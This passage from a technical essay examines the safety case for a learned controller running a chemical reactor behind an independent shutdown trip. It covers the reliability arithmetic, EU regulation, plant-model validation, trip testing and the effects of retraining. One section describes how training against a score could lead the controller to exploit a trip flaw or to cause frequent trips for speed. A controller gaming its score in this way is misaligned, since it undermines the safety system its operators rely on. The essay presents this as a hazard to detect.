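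Littlewood and Rushby also analyse aircraft designs in which a simple channel monitors the complex one that does the ordinary work, an arrangement closer to the reactor's. Their calculation multiplies the rate of dangerous excursions by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. With 10 excursions a year and a tolerable rate of 0.001 bursts a year, the assessor would have to be 99.99 per cent sure that the trip contains no design fault, including a wrong setting. That confidence would be hard to justify even for a trip with a single threshold. They also leave out hardware failures because they regard them as small compared with design faults, but for a valve that can stick, hardware failure is probably the larger risk.

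The result is more useful for two shutdown channels. The reactor could have a programmable trip that uses the temperature and its rate of rise, backed by a hard-wired switch with a fixed temperature setting. If the programmable trip fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the switch has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a design fault, the chance that design faults make both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. This bound doesn't cover valve failures, so the two channels should also close different valves.

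### Training the network with the trip connected

Training a network to control equipment can undermine its independence from the trip, a problem that ordinary controllers do not have. Suppose the trip has a flaw that makes it miss a rapid rise immediately after a restart. A network that trains with the trip connected loses a batch whenever the trip acts, and keeps the batch when the flaw prevents it from acting. Training may therefore favour heating hard just after a restart, even though the network has no information about the flaw. If so, the distribution of demands depends on the trip's flaws, and multiplying an average demand rate by an average failure probability is no longer safe.

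Training can also produce a controller that causes trips as part of normal operation. Suppose the training score awards one point for each minute saved and deducts 50 points for each trip. Heating at full power saves five minutes per batch and causes a trip in 2 per cent of batches. The average gain is 5 − 1 = 4 points per batch, so training favours full power. In a plant that runs 500 batches a year, this policy places 10 demands a year on the safety system. The deduction would have to exceed 250 points per trip before training stopped favouring full power, and the developers might not know this until the trips began.

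Winther and Fredriksen say that the AI can keep learning during operation because a monitor and the old control logic sit in front of a separate safety function. They present this as a consequence of the design and do not test how learning changes the number of demands on the safety function. The theoretical result described earlier shows that a controller can still reach the best long-run performance behind a safety filter, but that performance may involve frequent interventions. Developers should record trips and near-trips during training and treat a rising number as a fault in the training score.

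### Whether extra demands are a safety problem

Winther and Fredriksen argue that an AI does not have to be safe to be used safely. They expect the safety functions to be triggered if the AI behaves unexpectedly, but class this as a reliability problem, which needs much less rigorous evidence than a safety problem. If a plant has an independent safety function and an AI replaces the plant's controller, they say, engineers need only show that the AI and its monitor do not affect that function.

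IET disagrees, warning that an AI may "increase the number of demands" on a safety system, which raises the risk of a wrong response. The demands may also put the equipment into an abnormal recovery state where harm is more likely. In the reactor, for example, each trip leaves a half-reacted batch that someone has to deal with.

The reactor's figures support IET. If the owner keeps the old safety function unchanged and the demand rate rises from 0.5 to 10 a year, bursts from hardware faults increase from 0.00085 to 0.0036 a year. Winther and Fredriksen's remedy is a monitor meant to return control to the old logic before the trip has to act. But if the safety case depends on the monitor to keep demands low, the monitor's performance becomes a safety claim, and the 10<sup>−5</sup> limit applies to it.

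The engineers' main thesis still holds if they redesign the safety function for frequent demands. If the rate of hidden faults is no higher than the tolerable rate of bursts, the number of demands hardly matters for hardware failures. It still matters for errors in the margin, valve wear and the hazards of recovery. The IET does not reject the arrangement, since it recommends a rule-based protective layer in many cases and doubts that AI could replace conventional safety systems.

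Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, consider the opposite case, in which the AI performs a safety-relevant task. They treat any control system as a black box in the hazard analysis, so an AI may need a SIL just as a relay does. Because an AI's errors are partly statistical, they would assign it part of the permitted rate of dangerous random failures. If the reactor had no separate trip and its network received half of the permitted 0.001 bursts a year, the network could cause only one burst in 2,000 years. By the 3/*T* rule, demonstrating this from experience alone would take 6,000 years without a failure. With a separate trip and a claim of 10 excursions a year, it takes less than four months.

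IEC 61508 also discourages using AI inside a safety function. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, note that Part 3 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, and conclude that the standard practically forbids it in many critical infrastructures. That conclusion is too broad for plants with separate shutdown systems, because the Part 3 entry concerns safety-related software, which does not include the reactor's network. Braband and Schäbe read the entry more narrowly still, as referring to AI that corrects faults in the control system. On their reading, it does not cover AI that runs the equipment, which is a feature of that system.

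*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong when engineers leave a component out of the safety analysis. The example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The usual analysis assigned no safety integrity level to unintended activation because the driver remains responsible for the car. But if the AI perception wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers may take their hands off the wheel just when they need to steer. A second analysis, of hazards that arise without any fault, rated the same event as potentially severe and not simple to control.

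The driver is the safety system in this example, and the AI's mistake weakens the protection the driver provides at the moment it creates the danger. This shows a failure of independence more than a general need to assure every AI component. Abbaspour and colleagues assume for the example that the remaining risk is too high, and have not measured how often this happens. They propose using diverse sensing to check that the car is on a permitted road, which restores some independence. The reactor's probe and spring are less vulnerable because what the network displays has no effect on them.

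### A learned controller on a distillation column

Chemical plants already use learned controllers. In 2022, the Japanese control-systems company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced that an AI had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. According to Yokogawa (2022), the AI controlled operations that existing methods could not handle, where people had previously set the valves by hand. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error against a score. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming.

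Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Yokogawa’s AI Is adopted at ENEOS Materials chemical plant* reports that the AI went on to control a distillation column there for almost a year. ENEOS Materials, formerly JSR's elastomers business, then formally adopted it (Yokogawa, 2023). The process continuously separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says the controller is still in use at the Yokkaichi plant and saves energy while maintaining product quality.

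Yokogawa says the 35-day test confirmed that reinforcement learning can be safely applied in an actual plant. This is plausible for the plant as a whole, but the test provides little statistical support for the safety of the controller itself. Even if nothing dangerous happened in those 840 hours, the 3/*T* rule would still allow a rate as high as about 31 dangerous failures a year. A full year without one would reduce this to three a year. These figures are useful as demand rates for a good shutdown system, but they are far from showing that the controller doesn't need one. Other plants would learn most from the number of trips on the column in the years before and after the AI took over.

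### EU law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. According to European Commission guidance, one way an AI system falls into this category is by being a safety component of a product covered by the EU product laws listed in the Act, or by being such a product itself. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment.

An AI is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, which means that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The reactor's network does not qualify in this way, because optimising performance is not a safety function. An AI is also a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The Commission gives the example of an AI that times the closing of lift doors. Its provider may want only an efficient lift, but a malfunction could injure someone.

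Whether the network is high-risk depends on whether its failure is considered with or without the shutdown system. A malfunction can burst the vessel if there is no shutdown system, but usually only ruins the batch if there is one. The Commission's guidance does not address separate shutdown systems, and its lift and lane-assistance examples focus on what the AI's own malfunction could do. A supplier should therefore not assume that adding a shutdown system takes the controller out of the high-risk category. Evidence that the system works would be the supplier's best argument, but a regulator might reject it.

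The EU has postponed these high-risk duties. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and gives more weight to the distinction between control and protection. It requires a third-party assessment for machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions. This requirement does not cover a learned controller that only moves a robot arm behind a conventional light curtain, because the controller does not ensure a safety function. The regulation still requires that self-evolving control systems do not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A manufacturer could use fixed mechanical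 stops or a separate position monitor to help meet that requirement without predicting every movement the controller might command.

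## Validating the trigger and the margin

The safety argument for the reactor depends on four numbers: a trigger at 189 °C, a response time of 6.5 seconds, a fastest rise of 0.5 °C a second, and a later rise of at most 5 °C from heat stored in the coil. The engineers must check these against the plant to show that a trip at 189 °C would keep the mixture below 200 °C, that the installed equipment completes the trip in time, and that both remain true as the valve ages and the developers retrain the network. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a correctly calculated trigger won't protect the reactor if the valve sticks, nor will a fast valve if the trigger is too high.

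### Proof on a plant model

A reachability tool calculates every state a model could reach from a given start under any combination of the uncertainties. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes this as a formal way to verify safety when the uncertainties have known bounds. For the reactor, the calculation starts when the reading reaches the trigger and allows any heating rate up to 0.5 °C a second, any instrument error up to 2 °C and any valve command. The hottest path peaks at 199.25 °C, which matches the margin calculation, so the trigger is correct for the model. Tools usually compute a set slightly larger than the true one, which errs on the safe side.

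The vessel may still behave differently from the model. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) distinguishes verification, which checks that a calculation implements its model accurately, from validation, which checks that the method reproduces the real facility's behaviour under relevant conditions. ONR considers validation harder and focuses its assessments on it.

A safety proof for the model also holds for the plant if the model is reachset-conformant, meaning that in every test case and at every moment, the model's set of possible outputs contains every output the plant can produce. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls this condition necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) applies it to a physical robot. The researchers run test cases, compute the model's set for the same inputs and starting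 states, and check that every measurement lies inside it. A model with enormous uncertainties would pass this check but be useless, so they look for the parameters that make the sets as small as possible while still containing all the measurements.

The reactor's engineers could fill the vessel with a harmless liquid, heat it at full power, close the valve and log the temperature with a reference thermometer. Suppose that in one of 20 trials the temperature rises by 5.3 °C after the valve has closed, but the model allows only 5 °C. The model is then not conformant, so the engineers raise the bound to 5.3 °C. The margin grows from 10.25 to 10.55 °C and the highest acceptable trigger becomes 189.45 °C, so a trigger of 189 °C is still low enough. The harmless liquid gives off no heat of its own, so the engineers also need laboratory measurements of the most reactive permitted mixture.

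Twenty trials cannot prove conformance. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* acknowledges that engineers can check it only for the samples they have. They should therefore include trials at the edges of the permitted range, such as the smallest batch, the hottest oil and a freshly cleaned coil, and keep some extra margin. The paper also says that the proof must use the same reachability algorithm as the conformance check, or a more cautious one. Otherwise, the measurements may have fit inside the reachable set only because the first algorithm made it wider, and a tighter algorithm could leave some of them outside.

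A trip that uses the rate of rise may need a stricter check. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) compares several forms of conformance. Reachset conformance requires each measurement to lie in the model's range for that moment, while trace conformance requires a single run of the model to match the whole sequence of measurements. A trip that calculates a rate responds to the sequence, so the engineers should check that the model can reproduce whole heating curves.

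### Searching for the worst approach

Engineers can also use a simulator to look for an approach to the boundary that the trip fails to stop. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines this method, called falsification, as finding a starting condition and an allowed input signal that make the simulated system violate its requirement. Each run gets a score, which for the reactor could be 200 minus the peak temperature in °C. An optimiser varies the valve commands to lower the score, and a negative score means the mixture passed 200 °C. To simplify the search, engineers often restrict the input to straight lines between values at evenly spaced times. If those values are ten seconds apart, the search cannot find a danger that arises only with faster valve pulses.

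For the reactor, the optimiser should set the valve commands directly, with the network left out of the simulation, so that the result does not depend on how the network currently behaves.

Suppose the search finds that keeping the valve almost closed for several minutes and then opening it fully heats the mixture at 0.6 °C a second. The oil became hotter while standing in the heater than it ever does in steady flow, and the engineers had assumed steady flow when they calculated the fastest rise. At the new rate, the margin is 0.6 × 6.5 + 2 + 6 = 11.9 °C, so the trigger has to come down to 188 °C unless the engineers limit the oil temperature. The search would not have found this problem in a simulator that held the oil temperature constant.

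A search that finds no violation is much weaker evidence than a proof that none exists. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) selected requirements for which a standard random search found a violation in 55 to 90 per cent of 1,000 attempts, so a single search missed an existing violation 10 to 45 per cent of the time. Repeating the search from different starting points helps, but not if the tool is unsuited to the problem. A comparison in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) includes two benchmark problems where one tool found no violation and another did.

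If the model heats too slowly, a proof gives false assurance and a search misses real violations, and neither result reveals the error. If the model heats too fast, a search reports violations that could not happen. Engineers can check these reports against a trial on the plant, though this takes time. To allow for the hidden errors, they can let the search vary the oil temperature, batch size and heat of reaction as well as the valve, and treat any peak above 199 °C as a failure. Jäger and colleagues' robot trials showed how large such model errors can be.

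### Testing the built system

The most convincing trip test covers the whole chain from the liquid to the closed valve. The engineers fill the vessel with a liquid that is stable well above 200 °C and has a similar heat capacity to the mixture. They leave the trigger at its stored value of 189 °C, fix the network's command at 100 per cent and let the trip act. If the instruments are accurate, the reference thermometer should show a peak of no more than 197.25 °C. Lowering the trigger to 120 °C for the test would be gentler, but it would leave the stored value untested, and someone might forget to restore it afterwards.

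Feeding an electrical signal into the logic unit is quicker and easier to repeat, but it bypasses the probe, its steel pocket and the transmitter. A technician who takes the probe out and dips it in a hot bath can underestimate its delay, because the test leaves out the pocket, which may be the slowest part. The technician can instead leave the probe in place, heat it briefly with an electric current and time how it cools.

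Engineers should time each stage separately and use the longest result, not the average. They should time the valve with oil flowing at full pressure and after it has stood still for a long time, because the first movement is often the slowest. Exercising or greasing the valve before the test may hide the fault the test is meant to find.

Suppose deposits slow the valve from 4 to 8 seconds. At 0.5 °C a second, the four extra seconds use up 2 °C of the margin:

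| | Valve closes in 4 s | Valve closes in 8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rise while the valve closes | 2 °C | 4 °C |
| Total margin needed | 10.25 °C | 12.25 °C |
| Highest permissible trigger | 189.75 °C | 187.75 °C |
| Worst peak with the trigger at 189 °C | 199.25 °C | 201.25 °C |

The valve still closes every time, so it would pass a test that checks only whether it closes. The test sheet also needs a time limit. Rounding the trigger down left 0.75 °C to spare, which allows an extra 1.5 seconds, so the limit is 5.5 seconds. If the valve took 4 seconds to close one year and 5 the next, it could exceed the limit before the following test, so the plant should clean it now.

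Normal tests do not show what happens when a part is broken, so engineers also inject faults. They write down the expected response first, then cut the probe's wire, lower the air pressure, block the air vent or remove the power. Some faults should trip the reactor, and others should raise an alarm. Holding the temperature signal at 165 °C will probably do neither, because the logic unit has only one probe and 165 °C is a normal reading. An alarm that compares this probe with the network's own probe would reveal the fault, but the connection must not be able to influence the trip.

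Fault injection can also reveal unknown dependencies. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a system whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. An equivalent test for the reactor is to disconnect the plant's data network, or flood it with traffic, and check that the trip still works at the same temperature and speed.

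Periodic proof tests look for hidden faults that develop after commissioning. Technicians can fully close the reactor's shutdown valve between batches and time how long it takes. In a plant that runs continuously, they may be able to move the valve only slightly. If a monthly partial movement finds 60 per cent of the hidden faults and a yearly full test finds the rest, the low-demand formula in HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives average failure probabilities of about 0.0001 for the first group and 0.0008 for the second, based on the reactor's 0.004 faults a year. The total is about 0.0009, compared with 0.002 for yearly tests alone. HSE also limits the formula to two demands per proof test.

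A partial movement does not show how long a full closure takes, so the full hot trip is worth repeating after major maintenance, even though it takes the reactor out of production. Faults that no test can find also accumulate. If these were a tenth of the total, they would add an average failure probability of 0.0004 × 20 / 2 = 0.004 over 20 years, twice the figure for yearly tests.

### How many demands without a failure

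A programmable trip can contain design faults that appear only for some sequences of readings. Testers can estimate how often this happens by presenting many realistic demands. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give the usual formula for *N* tests without a failure:

(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup> = *α*

*q* is the upper bound on the failure probability and 1 − *α* is the confidence. With *q* at 0.001, *N* is about 3,000 for 95 per cent confidence and about 4,600 for 99 per cent. A system that failed on one demand in 1,000 would have a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. Showing that the failure probability is below a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

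*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes two meanings of 95 per cent confidence. In the classical sense, the figure measures how severely the tests would have challenged an unreliable system. Ladkin and Littlewood give the other meaning, a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. Finding that probability requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an assessor's beliefs before the tests. If the assessor begins by treating every failure probability as equally likely, the two methods need almost the same number of tests.

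Bishop and Povyakalo report that the computer-based primary protection system at Sizewell B was tested with 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of 0.001 per demand. By the formula, 5,000 tests without a failure give slightly more than 99 per cent confidence in that claim. For the chemical reactor, simulating a demand in which the mixture heats from 160 to 200 °C takes about 90 seconds, so 3,000 such tests would take about 75 hours on a test bench. Accumulating 3,000 real demands at ten a year would take 300 years.

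These tests give almost no information about whether a valve will corrode. Validating the reactor's shutdown system requires evidence about two quantities, which *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* distinguishes. Bernoulli-pfd is the constant probability that software fails on a random demand, which the test count bounds. PFDavg is the average unavailability of equipment that develops faults and stays faulty until someone repairs it.

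Statistical tests add little for a trip that compares one reading with one threshold, since a technician can check that directly. They are more useful for a trip that calculates a rate of rise from stored readings. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends such tests for software validation at SIL 4. But according to a common position of nuclear regulators, published by ONR, an assessment of software cannot be limited to testing the finished product, because the quality of its specification, design and coding also matters.

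### Whether the tests resemble real demands

The count of 3,000 is valid only under certain conditions. Bishop and Povyakalo list those in IEC 61508: the test demands have the same mix as demands in service, the tests are independent, a dependable mechanism detects any failure, and there are more than 100 tests, none of which fails. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the software must start each test from a known state. The rate-of-rise trip stores recent readings, but it can meet this condition if each test presents a complete heating curve and the unit then resets.

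Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have an identical distribution to those in the records, not just a similar one. They give the example of software that switches into a maintenance mode, and stops doing its job, when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The operating records contain no such combination because nobody regarded maintenance as normal use. If the combination occurs now and then in a new plant, the software fails each time, although the old and new inputs are otherwise the same. Few plants could show that they meet this condition literally, but it is still a good reason to distrust a number taken from someone else's operating history.

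It is also easy to assume wrongly that tests are independent. If 3,000 tests repeat one heating curve with slightly different noise, they provide little more evidence than one test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. Salako and Zhao also show how to include doubts about independence in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) says that testers should generate each case at random, with the same probability that it has in real operation.

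After a test fails and the fault is corrected, it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the calculation, and assume that the repair changed nothing, than to start counting again. Littlewood and Wright found this in 1997, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports. Suppose the reactor's owner wants a 95 per cent probability that the trip will handle its next 20 demands. If every failure probability is considered equally likely before testing, this takes 379 tests without a failure, or 770 tests with one failure. If the 300th test fails, starting again requires 379 more tests, whereas counting the failure requires 470 more.

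A claim of 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001 needs about 3,000 tests with no failures, or about 4,740 with one. If the failure comes after roughly the 1,750th test, starting again takes more tests in total than continuing. A cautious assessor can ask for whichever total is larger.

### What survives retraining

Retraining changes the commands that the network sends, so it can change the mixture of demands. In an example by Bishop and Povyakalo, testers divide 3,000 tests among five classes of demand, and the rarest class gets only six. The 95 per cent bound on the failure probability is about 0.001. If that class then grows from 0.2 to 10.2 per cent of demands, the bound rises to 0.04. The software hasn't changed, but six tests provide very little evidence about a class that now makes up about a tenth of demands.

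With 300 extra tests on the rare class, the bound rises only to 0.0022. With 300 extra in every class, or 1,500 in all, it stays at 0.001 as long as no class's share grows by more than ten percentage points. More testing may be better for a learned controller. It follows from the paper's formula that 3,000 tests in every class, or 15,000 in all, support the claim for any mixture of the five classes. These would take about 16 days on the reactor's test bench. Retraining could then void the result only by creating a kind of demand that fits none of the classes, or by changing what is typical within one.

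Most of the other evidence survives because it assumed the worst command that the valve can carry out:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof on the plant model for any valve command | Still valid |
| Instrument errors and response times | Still valid |
| Fault injection and proof tests | Still valid |
| 3,000 bench tests in every class of demand | Still valid unless the demands within a class change or a new class appears |
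| Bench tests in proportion to the old demands | Recalculate for the new mixture |
| Demand rate from operating records | Collect again |
| A margin based on the old network's heating rates | Void |

This favours the separate safety system, because the expensive trials on the vessel do not have to be repeated every month. But developers often make other changes at the same time. If the new version also controls the oil pump, or the plant installs a larger heater for it, the worst case changes and the proof has to be redone. IET therefore recommends configuration control over data and AI algorithm development as well as hardware and software. Someone who knows which assumptions the margin depends on should approve each release.

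Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of safety-argument templates at Adelard for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They expect regression tests after retraining, to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. The reactor's safety case needs these tests only to help estimate the demand rate. The plant could first run the new network with its output disconnected, then connect it to one reactor for a few weeks with an operator present. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest a phased release of this kind, because the full effect of changing a learned component can be hard to determine in advance.

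### A short safety case for the reactor

A safety case makes a claim about a system and supports it with arguments and evidence, which is how Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022) defines assurance cases in general. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for a monitored system contains a claim for each part: that the learned component has some required property, that the guards detect when the system is about to leave its permitted region, and that the recovery action brings it back. A side claim justifies why these claims are enough together. The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, and the engineers have to answer each one.

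Their worked example is a camera that recognises objects for a vehicle, and it needs evidence that the recognition is good. The reactor's safety case can replace this with a much weaker claim about the network. Adapted in this way, it could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall: overheating bursts the vessel less than once in 1,000 years | The claims below | A route to overheating that the hazard analysis missed |
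| Guard: the trip starts while the mixture is still recoverable | Plant-model proof, vessel trials, calibration, bench tests | A stopped stirrer lets the liquid at the wall overheat unseen |
| Recovery: the valve closes within 5.5 seconds and the mixture stays below 200 °C | Hot trip tests, timed closures | Deposits slow the valve between tests |
| Network: it causes no more than two demands a year and cannot affect the trip | Trip counter, wiring inspection, fault injection | Retraining, or a shared update tool |
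| Side claim: guard, recovery and demand limit together meet the target | Calculation of the burst rate, search for common causes | The same wrong model trained the network and set the margin |
| Change: the claims stay true in service | Operating records, review of every change | A new recipe or heater goes in without a review |

The side claim has to be supported with numbers. The trip counter enforces a limit of two demands a year. At that rate, with monthly tests of the whole chain, hidden hardware faults cause about 0.0003 bursts a year. The assumed error in the margin adds 0.0002. The total of 0.0005 is half the rate the owner tolerates, and the other half has to cover common-cause failures and anything the tests cannot find.

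Bloomfield and colleagues include three defeaters that apply here: guards that respond too slowly, tests that do not cover the whole permitted region, and monitors that go out of date. Testing the temperature trip would not resolve the problem with the stirrer, so the reactor also needs the separate safety function based on motor power. Without it, the first claim in the table is false.

### Records to keep in service

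Operating records show whether the assumptions behind these claims are still true. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of hazard logs and incident reports to check the assumed hazard frequencies. For the reactor, the most useful records cover trips, near approaches to the trigger, and the temperature after each trip.

Each trip record should give the cause, the heating rate, the valve command and the time the valve took to close. Too many trips would show that the claimed demand rate is too low. If the true rate were two a year, two trips in the same month would happen by chance only about once in 80 months, so the engineers should investigate without waiting for a third. If most trips used to be slow drifts but most now happen at full power, the mix of demands has changed and the bench tests need recalculating.

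Near approaches are batches that pass, say, 180 °C without reaching the trigger. They should be more common than trips and so give earlier warning. An increase from one a month to one a week after an update would suggest that the new network operates closer to the boundary and will soon cause more trips. A year without near approaches is encouraging but does not justify raising the trigger, because the margin never depended on how well the network performs.

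The overshoot is how far the reading rises past 189 °C after a trip. If the heating rate was steady until the valve closed, the overshoot should be no more than that rate multiplied by 16.5 seconds (6.5 for the response and 10 for the stored heat). The limit is therefore 8.25 °C at the fastest rate and 3.3 °C at 0.2 °C a second. If a trip at 0.2 °C a second overshoots by 5 °C, the mixture peaks at about 194 °C and nobody is in danger, but the same fault at full power could take it past 200 °C. If the record shows that the valve closed in 4 seconds, either the probe has become slower or the coil stores more heat than the model allows. A constant error in the probe does not affect this check, because it shifts both readings equally.

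Records from ordinary batches can also be used to check the figure for the fastest temperature rise. Whenever the valve has been fully open for a minute, the mixture should warm by no more than 0.5 °C a second. The 0.75 °C left by rounding covers a rate of up to about 0.545 °C a second. If the mixture warms faster than that, the trigger is too high, even if the reactor has never tripped.

The plant should also compare the readings from the safety system's probe with those from the network's. If the network's probe reads above 191 °C and the trip has not acted, one of the two instruments is wrong by more than expected. Operators should stop the heating by hand and treat the safety probe as faulty until a calibration shows otherwise.
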